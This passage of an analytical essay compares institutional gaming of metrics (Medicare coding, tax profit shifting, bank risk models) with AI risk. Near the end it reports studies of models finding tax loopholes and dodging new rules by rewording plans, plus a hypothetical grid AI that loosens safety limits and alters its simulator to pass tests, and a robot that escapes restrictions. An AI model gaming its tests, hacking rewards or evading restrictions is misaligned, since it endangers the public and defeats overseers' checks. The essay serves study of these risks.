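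CMS officials have published a lower estimate, based on V28, a revised risk model that the agency phased in between 2024 and 2026. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, explain that the officials applied V28 to 2022 data and found an excess of only 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the legal cut. The calculation assumes that insurers don't change their coding in response to the new model, so Adler and colleagues think it probably overstates how well the reform works.

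Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, contrasts this 1.5% to 2% with a MedPAC estimate of 10%. The fair comparison is with the 4% that MedPAC projects for 2026, after the cut and under the new model. Buck's stronger point is that MedPAC's figures are estimates. In 2025 MedPAC put that year's extra coding at 16% before the cut, and it has since lowered the figure to 12%, mainly because of newer data.

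Insurers also object that MedPAC counts what the private plans cost but ignores what members get. The USC Schaeffer Center replies that MedPAC set out to answer a budget question, and that its leaders acknowledge some of the extra money pays for better benefits.

### Where lawful coding becomes fraud

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a health group based in California, agreed to pay $556 million in the largest Medicare Advantage fraud settlement so far. A diagnosis from an outpatient visit counts toward payment only if the patient saw a clinician face to face and the condition required or affected care at that visit. According to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the records of past visits,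 sometimes more than a year later. The department alleged that Kaiser linked bonuses to targets for added diagnoses, and that many of these diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit.

Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing and described the case as a dispute over how to interpret Medicare's requirements. No court has found it liable. Under those requirements, a claim for an illness the patient really has can still be false if the doctor didn't deal with the illness at that visit. But an insurer that sends a nurse to the same patient's home and records the same illness there may be within the rules.

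Two former employees, Ronda Osinek and James Taylor, brought the lawsuits behind the settlement, and the whistleblowers' share under the False Claims Act is $95 million. Osinek filed in August 2013, more than 12 years before the settlement. The government alleged in its complaint that Kaiser received about $1 billion in improper payments for roughly half a million diagnoses added between 2009 and 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. If that is right, Kaiser paid back a little over half of what it gained. A penalty smaller than the gain can't meet the deterrence condition even when detection is certain, although legal costs and bad publicity add to the penalty.

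The settlement is also a poor guide to who gains most from coding. The managed care journal AJMC (2025) reports that UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the $33 billion that extra coding brought insurers in 2021, while Kaiser's risk scores were below the industry average. A Senate report in January 2026 accused UnitedHealth of gaming the system. The company disputed the findings and has long denied that its coding leads to improper payments.

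### Why the government puts up with it

An overseer who wants to save money should stop tightening a rule when another dollar of checking saves less than a dollar, so some gaming survives even under the best policy. For instance, if reviewing one member's records costs $50, reviews are worthwhile at an insurer where each one recovers $200 on average, but wasteful where each one recovers $10.

Medicare seems to be well short of that point. Federal inspectors audited diagnoses of types they considered high-risk and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. For one kind of stroke diagnosis the figure was 96%, mostly because the stroke had happened in the past. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking insurers' contracts by how heavily they code, so that auditors can start with the most likely offenders. In November 2026 CMS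 proposed audit changes that it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026). But auditors have to accept a diagnosis that is true and properly documented, however much it adds to the bill.

CMS could offset the average effect of coding without audits by raising the across-the-board cut from 5.9% to 9.3%. The table shows what different insurers would receive for a member who would bring in $1,000 under traditional Medicare's coding habits.

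| How much the insurer codes | Before any cut | After a 5.9% cut | After a 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as traditional Medicare | $1,000 | $941 | $907 |
| 10% more | $1,100 | $1,035 | $998 |
| 20% more | $1,200 | $1,129 | $1,088 |

The larger cut would roughly correct payments on average, but it would take another $34 from an insurer that never coded more than traditional Medicare and still overpay the heaviest coder by $88. A uniform cut is easy to apply but unfair to honest insurers, and a fair one would require CMS to know how much each insurer overcodes.

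More detailed rules can't settle every case either. Kidney disease alone has four payment groups, and there are thousands of diagnosis codes, so doctors and insurers will always have choices that the rule writers didn't foresee. Tax avoidance persists for a similar reason.

Gaming can be hard to tell from good care, as with dementia diagnoses. Medicare stopped paying private plans extra for patients with dementia in 2014, partly because of concerns about overcoding, and resumed in 2020. New diagnoses in those plans then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare. Zissimopoulos, Joyce and Jacobson (2023), in *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment*, note that the payment gives insurers a reason both to find cases that doctors had missed and to exaggerate. We can't tell from the number of diagnoses alone how much of the rise came from each.

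The people who gain from the extra payments also have more reason to fight over them than the people who pay for them. Private plans receive an average of $2,660 per member in 2026 to provide extras such as dental care and lower charges, and these extras are the main reason people join. MedPAC estimates that the $76 billion adds only about $175 a year to each beneficiary's premium, including for those in traditional Medicare, and taxpayers cover the rest.

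CMS faced this pressure in 2026. In January it proposed to update the risk model again and to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers had not tied to a particular visit. Under the proposal, payments would have risen 0.09% in 2027. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, accepted limits on chart reviews but objected to the combined effect on funding. The proposal drew nearly 47,000 comments, a record, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In April the agency kept most of the chart-review rule but dropped the new model, saying the market needed more time to adjust to the last one. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) put the final increase at 2.48%, or over $13 billion. Most of the gain over the proposed rate came from dropping the model.

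Overseers can also share the credit for good numbers. Officials who run a popular program would like to report that its payments are accurate. Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, wrote the lower estimate of extra coding with three co-authors, so he was assessing a program he runs, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### States that lowered the pass mark

American school testing is a simpler case of an overseer who gains from a better number. The No Child Left Behind law of 2002 required states to make all pupils "proficient" by 2014, and schools that fell behind faced sanctions. But each state chose its own test and decided what score counted as proficient, so it could raise its pass rate by lowering the pass mark, without any teacher altering an answer or drilling a class.

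Researchers can detect when a state lowers its standard by using NAEP, a national test whose scores no school has a reason to inflate. If 70% of a state's fourth-graders pass the state test, researchers find the NAEP score that 70% of the state's fourth-graders reach. If that score falls from 210 to 200 over two years, the state's standard has become easier to meet. In 2009 the federal education statistics agency used this method to show that 15 states had lowered at least one of their standards between 2005 and 2007. Some may have done so unintentionally when they introduced a new test.

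Lowering a pass mark was legal, and almost everyone benefited in the short run. Schools avoided sanctions, state officials could announce progress, and parents got good news. The pupils who passed without learning enough had the most to lose, and few of them could have known this.

### Revising the metric

An overseer who can't forbid lawful gaming can still reduce the gain from it by changing the metric. V28 did this by removing about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially easy to exploit and limiting the value of others. For example, private insurers had recorded diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did. CMS gave diabetes the same value with or without complications, so insurers no longer gain by recording the complications.

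The revision worked well. In 2024, extra coding would have raised scores by about 18% under the old model but only 9% under V28. The reduction was uneven, though it was largest for the insurers that had coded most heavily. Three insurers with almost identical coding under the old model, between 14.5% and 14.9%, ended up at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28. Insurers had an incentive to warn that lower payments would mean worse benefits, but the money available for extra benefits reached a record in 2026. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that favors lower payments, cites evidence that insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of the lost revenue.

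An earlier revision shows that such gains can fade. Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a model that also removed some overused diagnoses. The table's estimates come from *The Medicare Advantage program*, by Hammond, Johnson and colleagues (2026) on MedPAC's staff.

| Year | Extra coding before the legal cut | Extra payments after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10% | $7 billion |
| 2017 | 8% | $4 billion |
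| 2019 | 11% | $10 billion |
| 2021 | 13% | $21 billion |
| 2023 | 17% | $38 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | $22 billion |

Extra coding more than doubled in the six years after 2017, though the pandemic may have distorted the later figures. V28 has brought it back only to its 2015 level, and the cost is now three times as high, partly because the program has grown. How long the improvement lasts depends on how quickly insurers adapt. Under the old model, extra coding grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year between 2019 and 2023, but by only 0.7 points the following year. At the faster rate, insurers would undo V28's 8.8-point reduction in five or six years, and at the slower rate in about 12 or 13.

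Correction was also slow. In 2016 MedPAC urged Congress to order a full correction, with scores based on two years of diagnoses, no credit for diagnoses found only in health assessments, and a cut large enough to remove any remaining gap. Congress hasn't ordered it. V28 began to affect payments in 2024 and took full effect in 2026. MedPAC estimates that extra coding will have cost Medicare $233 billion between 2007 and 2026. The New England bank that paid its loan officers by volume abandoned the scheme within about a year, but it was losing its own money and didn't need anyone else's agreement.

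Revising a metric also provokes opposition from those who have done well under the old one. In November 2026 CMS proposed changes to Medicare Advantage's quality ratings that would cut payments by more than $100 billion over a decade. MedPAC had long complained that the ratings are a poor measure of quality. But 64% of members are in plans that earn a bonus from them, and litigation is almost certain, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*.

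The new rule on chart reviews takes effect in 2027 and will show how quickly insurers can adapt. CMS expects it to lower risk scores by about 1.5%. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, points out that the excluded diagnoses added about 1.8% to scores in 2021, so the agency seems to assume that insurers will recover few of them by other means. An insurer could recover one simply by having a doctor record it at the member's next visit.

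## What limits gaming by those more skilled than their overseers?

Multinational companies and large banks know far more about their own business than the officials who tax and regulate them, and can usually hire better-paid experts. They are probably the closest human parallel to an AI system more capable than its supervisors. Both have gamed their metrics on a large scale for decades. Officials have done best against them by using crude rules that leave little room for cleverness and facts reported by third parties.

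### Moving profit to a lower tax rate

A country taxes the profit a company reports there as a proxy for the profit it earns there. A subsidiary that makes $100 million in a country with a 25% tax rate can pay all of it to an affiliate in a country with no corporate tax, as a royalty for the group's brand and patents. The group then saves $25 million, although its customers, staff and factories stay where they were. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a transaction to fall under a lighter rule without changing its economic substance.

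Tax law tries to prevent this by requiring affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. But a patent that only one company uses has no market price. An inspector who thinks the royalty should have been $40 million must argue with valuation experts who know the business better.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens. American companies shift twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings. The method compares profits per dollar of wages at foreign-owned and local companies. In several low-tax countries, the foreign-owned companies were roughly ten times as profitable. If the foreign companies in a haven pay $1 billion in wages and report $5 billion in profit, while local companies earn 40 cents for each dollar of wages,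 the method treats $400 million as normal profit and $4.6 billion as shifted.

Outside havens, multinationals are less profitable than local firms, and local firms do about equally well in havens and elsewhere, according to the EU Tax Observatory's summary of *The missing profits of nations*. This is evidence against two explanations for multinationals' high profits in havens, that multinationals are better run and that havens are better places to do business. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an earlier version of the study confused evasion with ordinary competition between countries for investment. Some havens do attract real work, so part of the 36% may be profit earned there. Much of the shifting is legal, but that is a separate question from how much there is.

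The share has hardly moved since. The EU Tax Observatory's 2023 report on global tax evasion put it at about 35% for 2022, or $1 trillion, despite international reforms agreed in 2015. Profit shifting still costs governments about 10% of the corporate tax they collect, according to a 2023 estimate cited by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*

### Why companies don't shift everything

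A company that can move a third of its foreign profit to a haven has an obvious reason to move the rest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) examines why companies don't use arbitrage more when it is so profitable. It builds on Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010), which is based partly on interviews with lawyers who structure deals. Fleischer identifies five limits: law, transaction costs, professional caution, ethics and politics.

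Transaction costs limit gaming more than one might expect. In 1983 the economist Joseph Stiglitz described techniques that would let investors avoid all tax on their investments and wages if financial markets were perfect. In real markets each technique has a cost. For example, an American investor who sells shares at a loss can't deduct the loss if they buy the shares back within 30 days. The investor could sell the shares to a friend who informally promises to sell them back on day 31, but the friend might keep them if the price rises.

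Complicated structures also make a company's accounts harder to follow, which makes it easier for managers to enrich themselves unnoticed. Share prices have sometimes fallen on news that a company was avoiding tax. But Fleischer concedes that shareholders worry about this less than theory predicts, and Enron ran thousands of such structures before it collapsed.

These costs burden the most skilled the least. Fleischer reports that large, well-governed companies with elite lawyers plan their taxes more aggressively than start-ups, many of which organize as corporations partly because the form that would save them tax is too complicated to run.

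Law firms have a reason to be cautious, because clients pay for an opinion that regulators will respect. Fleischer thinks this restraint has weakened. A client who dislikes one firm's advice can ask another, and many partners now earn more if they bring in more business. Younger lawyers also tend to read tax statutes literally and give less weight to what Congress intended. Fleischer doubts ever having met a lawyer with ethical qualms about regulatory arbitrage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, similarly describes how calculating attitudes to compliance spread from offshore finance to ordinary business, but rejects the conclusion that all regulation is futile.

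Competition among the gamers doesn't limit this gaming either. When traders exploit a difference between two prices, their trades push the prices together until the opportunity disappears. Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect. The tax saving on the thousandth royalty is as large as on the first, so the opportunity lasts until someone changes the rule.

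### Rules that look at substance

The simplest legal response is to ban each scheme once officials discover it. Fleischer cites small landowners in ancient Rome who sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, then went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368. Bans like this usually work against the scheme they describe, but people can still use a new scheme until officials discover and ban it.

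A broader rule can stop schemes its drafters never imagined. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American doctors and dentists bought shares in partnerships that borrowed heavily to buy assets such as alpaca farms. The farms produced losses on paper, which investors deducted from their other income. Congress responded by letting passive investors deduct such losses only from passive income. A dentist could still claim the full deduction by taking an active part in running the farm, but few dentists had the time. Officials didn't need to understand alpaca farming or guess which asset promoters would choose next.

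Courts can also judge a tax scheme after the fact. Under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into law in 2010, a court can disregard a transaction that changes little except the taxes owed. This reduces the advantage of the more skilled side, because a judge has to understand only one finished scheme rather than foresee every possible scheme, as a rule writer would. Countries including Canada, Australia and Germany have general anti-avoidance rules that work similarly.

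Fleischer thinks such rules help but fall well short of solving the problem. Provisions that depend on the taxpayer's motive have often failed, and vague standards make honest companies unsure whether their deals are safe. Judgment after the fact is also slow. In 2016 the European Commission decided, under rules on state subsidies, that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages between 2003 and 2014. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024, so Apple owed about €13 billion, some of it two decades late.

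### A minimum tax

A minimum tax limits the gain without any argument about what a patent is worth. In the royalty example, officials calculate that the group has paid nothing on $100 million in the haven and charge it 15%. The group now saves $10 million instead of $25 million. Better valuation experts can't increase the saving on each dollar shifted, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the royalty was fair.

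Many countries began applying a 15% minimum tax to large multinationals in 2024, under a plan known as Pillar Two. If a group pays less than 15% in some country, the parent company's government can collect the shortfall under the Income Inclusion Rule. If that government doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the Undertaxed Profits Rule.

The United States objected and threatened to raise taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to its companies. On January 5, 2026, the OECD, which coordinates the plan, announced an agreement among more than 140 countries. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that the agreement exempts groups with American parent companies from both rules for financial years beginning in 2026 or later. No other country qualified when the law firm Loyens & Loeff reviewed the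 agreement. Each country must write the exemption into its own rules, and Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) says the EU has confirmed that the exemption will apply. American groups must still comply with the rules for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026).

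Despite the exemption, American groups still owe any minimum tax that the haven itself charges, as well as an American minimum tax on their foreign profits. But the American tax pools profits from all foreign countries. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country with no tax and $100 million in one that charges 28%. A 15% minimum applied country by country would cost it another $15 million. Under the American tax it would owe roughly nothing more, because it has already paid 14% on the whole pool.

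Milin and Georges, who work for a group that campaigns against tax havens, call the system flawed in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax. The episode shows that a crude rule is vulnerable to political negotiation. Companies couldn't easily game the calculation, but the government of the country whose companies shift the most profit could negotiate an exemption from it.

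### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators went further than tax officials and let the more skilled side, the banks, do some of the measuring. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The international minimum is 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% needs $8 million of capital.

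Under rules that took effect in Europe in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. Regulators allowed this because a bank knows its borrowers better than a government does. But a bank also gains when its model underestimates risk, because it can then hold less capital. The rules required capital equal to 8% of a loan's risk-weighted value, so a $100 million loan required $8 million at a weight of 100% but only $3.2 million at a weight of 40%.

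*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German bank loans under the old and new rules in the same period, which was possible because banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. An earlier version of the paper reported that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models needed less capital than loans under the standard weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk.

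Banks that gained more from low risk estimates underreported risk by more. The 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain this pattern, though it would have made even a model built in good faith look too optimistic. Behn and colleagues also found that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones, as one would expect if only large banks could spread the cost of building models over enough loans.

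Two American studies found ways to detect the bias without building a better model. The first, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), covers bank trading. Each bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. A regulator who can't follow the model can still count the days when losses exceed the estimate. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its estimate more often, so its reports were less reliable when it was weaker.

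Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks that shared the same large loans. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, any disagreement came from the banks. Those with less capital tended to report lower risk. This comparison lets a regulator use one bank's expertise to check another's estimates, but it would miss an error that all the banks shared.

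### A floor under the models

After the crisis, regulators added two crude limits. The output floor, agreed in 2017, stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. The table treats the $100 million loan as if it were the whole bank.

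| Rule | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| Standard weight of 100% | $8 million |
| Bank's model gives 40%, no floor | $3.2 million |
| Same model, with the EU's 2026 floor of 55% | $4.4 million |
| Same model, with the full floor of 72.5% | $5.8 million |
| Leverage ratio alone | $3 million |

With the full floor in place, no model can reduce the requirement by more than 27.5%, even if regulators don't know the model is flawed. The leverage ratio matters when a model gives a very low weight. At a weight of 20%, the loan would need only $1.6 million of capital without the leverage ratio.

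The EU introduced the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% by 2030, with easier treatment for some loans until the end of 2032. Britain is due to introduce it in January 2027. Congress was stricter in 2010, when it required large American banks to meet their minimum under the standard weights as well as under their own models, which amounts to a floor of 100%.

These limits have drawbacks. A floor can raise the capital requirement for a bank whose loans really are safe. Under a leverage ratio, $100 million of government bonds requires the same $3 million of capital as $100 million of risky loans, so a bank limited mainly by that rule can earn more on its capital by replacing the bonds with the loans. In November 2025 American regulators relaxed a stricter version of the ratio for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged them from trading government bonds. A regulator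 can reduce these drawbacks by adjusting a crude rule for risk, but each adjustment gives banks something new to game.

Behn and colleagues concluded in a policy brief that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than adding complexity. But even simple rules need inputs that banks can't easily manipulate. In many countries the standard weights depend partly on credit ratings, which banks learned to game with mortgage securities before 2008.

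### Facts reported by someone else

Most people pay income tax honestly, and evidence from Denmark suggests that this is mainly because they have little chance to cheat. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had failed to report about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authority, and around 40% of the income that no one else reported. Evasion in the same society, under the same tax rates, therefore ranged from almost none to widespread depending on who reported the income.

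An employer could agree with its staff to report lower wages and share the saving. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) explains why this rarely works in large firms. Any employee who knows about the arrangement can expose it, and the tax authority doesn't need clever inspectors to benefit. If each employee has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, a firm with five employees has about a 98% chance (0.995^5) of keeping the secret that year, while a firm with 1,000 employees has less than a 1% chance.

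Rich people receive more of their income in forms that employers don't report and auditors have trouble finding. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random audits by the US tax authority with the findings of other investigations. The random audits missed most evasion through foreign accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that people in the bottom half of the income distribution fail to report 7% of their income, and the top 1% more than 20%, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated schemes that the audits missed.

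Their explanation is that good concealment has a large fixed cost. A structure that costs $50,000 to set up isn't worth it for someone hiding $10,000 of income, but it is for someone hiding $5 million. The exact figures depend on how economists allocate unobserved income, and some assign less of it to the highest earners.

Outside information can still expose wealthy tax evaders. Banks in more than 100 countries now report foreigners' accounts to tax authorities. The EU Tax Observatory's 2023 report estimated that offshore evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade, while profit shifting by companies had not fallen. Evasion through a secret account depends on the government not knowing about it. Multinationals often shift profits through structures they have disclosed to the authorities, so more information doesn't stop them unless the rules also change.

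New American accounting rules require companies to give more detail about the taxes they pay and where, which should help show how much publicity adds to other limits on gaming. The FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) reports that large American companies often pay more tax abroad than at home. Investors and legislators can use that information, but the disclosures don't increase the tax companies owe.

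### Using AI to find loopholes

Overseers could narrow the gap in skill by using AI to search their own rules for loopholes. Fratrič and colleagues built a prototype that does this for a small part of tax law. They translated selected American, European and Bermudian rules into computer code and invented a company with fixed sales in four countries. The program generated thousands of ways to organize the company and calculated the profit after tax for each.

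All the complete plans produced the same sales, so under well-designed law they should have left similar profits. Instead the profits clustered at distinct levels, and the most profitable plans relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions that were part of the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme real companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The researchers already knew of the scheme and chose which laws to include, so they showed that the method can recognize a loophole but did not test whether it can search a whole tax code.

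Language models can sometimes produce working tax schemes from the text of the law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the scheme itself. A tax lawyer judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven.

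One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer holds most of a shared fund, and the fund makes two opposite bets so that one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year. If each bet moves by $10 million and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 10%, the taxpayer reports a $9 million loss and a $1 million gain, although the fund has broken even.

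Many tax schemes need only be plausible enough to avoid a penalty, because the taxpayer hopes to avoid an audit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore also asked newer models to judge schemes, including versions the researchers had deliberately broken. Claude 4 accepted 20 of the 36 broken schemes as potentially viable, so a tax agency using such a model would have to sort through many false alarms. The researchers gave all 36 schemes to the US tax authority and published only five, but taxpayers can run the same kind of search. An expert took at least nine hours to reconstruct each known scheme, and many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. Today's models are far more capable than those from 2024, and if AI does that work cheaply, people who could never afford elaborate tax planning may start to use it.

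The researchers in those tests asked for tax schemes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked. They simulated 32 real sets of rules, on subjects from airline tickets to drug patents, as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to propose plans, rewarding it for good outcomes under the rules, and it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes.

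The training may not have taught the model most of them. Without further training, the same model recovered 54% in an equal number of sampled plans, perhaps because it had already read about these well-known cases. In invented settings, the trained model did no better than the best of the simpler searches. Another AI model simulated the outcomes, so the results don't measure how much money such plans would make in practice.

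Each time the model exploited a loophole, Liu and colleagues added a rule against it. In longer runs on five sets of rules, the best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding further loopholes through all 100 rounds. Some of its later plans used the same trick but adopted the wording of the new rule. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found, as one would expect when the best plans break no rule and so incur no penalty. The researchers didn't test a general ceiling on the reward, which would limit the gain from even an unnoticed loophole.

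## Does bounded gaming by institutions count against fears of an AI catastrophe?

Companies, schools and hospitals have optimized imperfect proxies for generations, often with skill, and the damage has stayed limited. One well-known argument for an AI catastrophe seems to imply that it should have been far worse. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out a representative version without taking a side on it. In simplified form, its premises are:

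1. Any goal that people specify for an AI system will be an imperfect proxy for what they value.
2. A system that optimizes such a proxy has a reason to disrupt what the proxy leaves out, because almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. Taken far enough, this disruption would kill everyone, since people need their environment to survive and might also get in the way.
4. A sufficiently powerful system could get around any restriction that people place on it.

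Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that has no such orders, or rub out the chalk.

The first premise applies to a hospital target as much as to an AI system's goal, and the second often holds for institutions too. An English hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 people lost their sight. But institutions haven't taken the disruption to an extreme, and restrictions on them have often worked.

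### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, support the second premise mathematically. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, but the AI system's proxy covers only a smaller number, *J*, of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. Neth's example with *x* and *y* is a case of this with two features and a proxy that covers one.

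Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the site starts with revenue at 1, engagement at 3 and the other two at about 6.7 each, a total of 17.4. As the system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the total can rise at first, reaching 20 if all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, a total of 14.1. The proxy rises from 4 to 14.1, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

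That is a loss but not a catastrophe, because nothing can fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where features can fall lower. For any level of value, however terrible, a system that pushes its proxy to the limit will end up below that level if at least one unmeasured feature can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that changing the world in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, roughly, if each feature matters less the more of it there is.

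The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimizes it completely. Institutions rarely meet either condition. Medicare revised its payment formula, Wells Fargo abolished its branch sales goals, and New York's teachers raised borderline exam scores but left most others alone. Bounded gaming by institutions is therefore consistent with the theorem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the proxy can keep an AI system useful. People must regularly reset it to the features they currently care about most. The system must not waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to react, or hinder them from changing its goal. These conditions are hard to meet even with human agents. Medicare insurers' extra coding roughly doubled between 2017 and 2023 before a new formula began to reduce it, and the insurers lobbied against further changes.

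### Why moderate skill can be safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the role of skill explicit for AI systems whose fixed goal rewards outcomes, however the system achieves them. The paper defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which is set no higher than the value that a system acting without any knowledge would achieve.

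One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. This risks a catastrophic blackout. A system acting at random would struggle to get even one software change accepted.

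Their theorem gives the least information about people's values that a goal must contain to be safe:

information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value from optimizing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the goal must then contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

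Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is prohibitive, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, but the theorem doesn't establish those figures. Its basic version also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, whereas a person who knows that a blackout in Ohio is bad can guess that one in Texas would be too. A second version allows for groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about the others.

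They also prove that a system with suitably limited capabilities can do better than no system, even with a crude goal. If they are right, moderately skilled optimizers of crude proxies can be useful. Human institutions have broadly fit that description, but we would expect the same record if optimization never became catastrophic.

Whether more optimization hurts also depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a proxy as the true goal plus an independent error, and finds that strong optimization is safe if extreme errors are rare enough. In the earlier example of school scores with bell-curve luck, about half of any lead over the average is real quality, so choosing schools with higher scores still tends to yield better schools. But if a clerical mistake adds 500 points to the score of one school in a thousand, the top school in a large country will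 almost certainly be one of the mistakes. It will probably be somewhat better than average, but far less good than its score suggests. That school is still fairly ordinary, not ruined, so catastrophe requires something more, such as a system that takes resources from things nobody measures.

### The argument from corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests a broader argument for AI risk by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". In the original argument, superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, these goals will probably be terrible for people, and the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. Corporations also pursue goals, maximizing revenue is not the same as promoting human welfare, and a large company can do far more than any individual. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, because it also seems to imply that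 corporations will destroy us, which few people believe.

Kuipers (2012) compared corporations with AI, calling them artificial agents that already share our world. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and wanted people to pay more attention to how corporations behave.

Grace anticipates the reply that corporations may be safe because they consist of humans who can rein them in, because they aren't smart enough, or because they aren't coherent enough, meaning that they don't consistently pursue one goal. If so, Grace says, the argument for AI risk has to include these conditions and explain why they don't protect us from AI. Grace and Young (2024) repeat the demand for an explanation in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

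This challenges the argument without implying that AI is safe. Grace considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely. She also observed that incentives keep most people with bad motives in line, but that the range of goals incentives can make safe is "probably smaller" for more capable agents.

### What corporations lack

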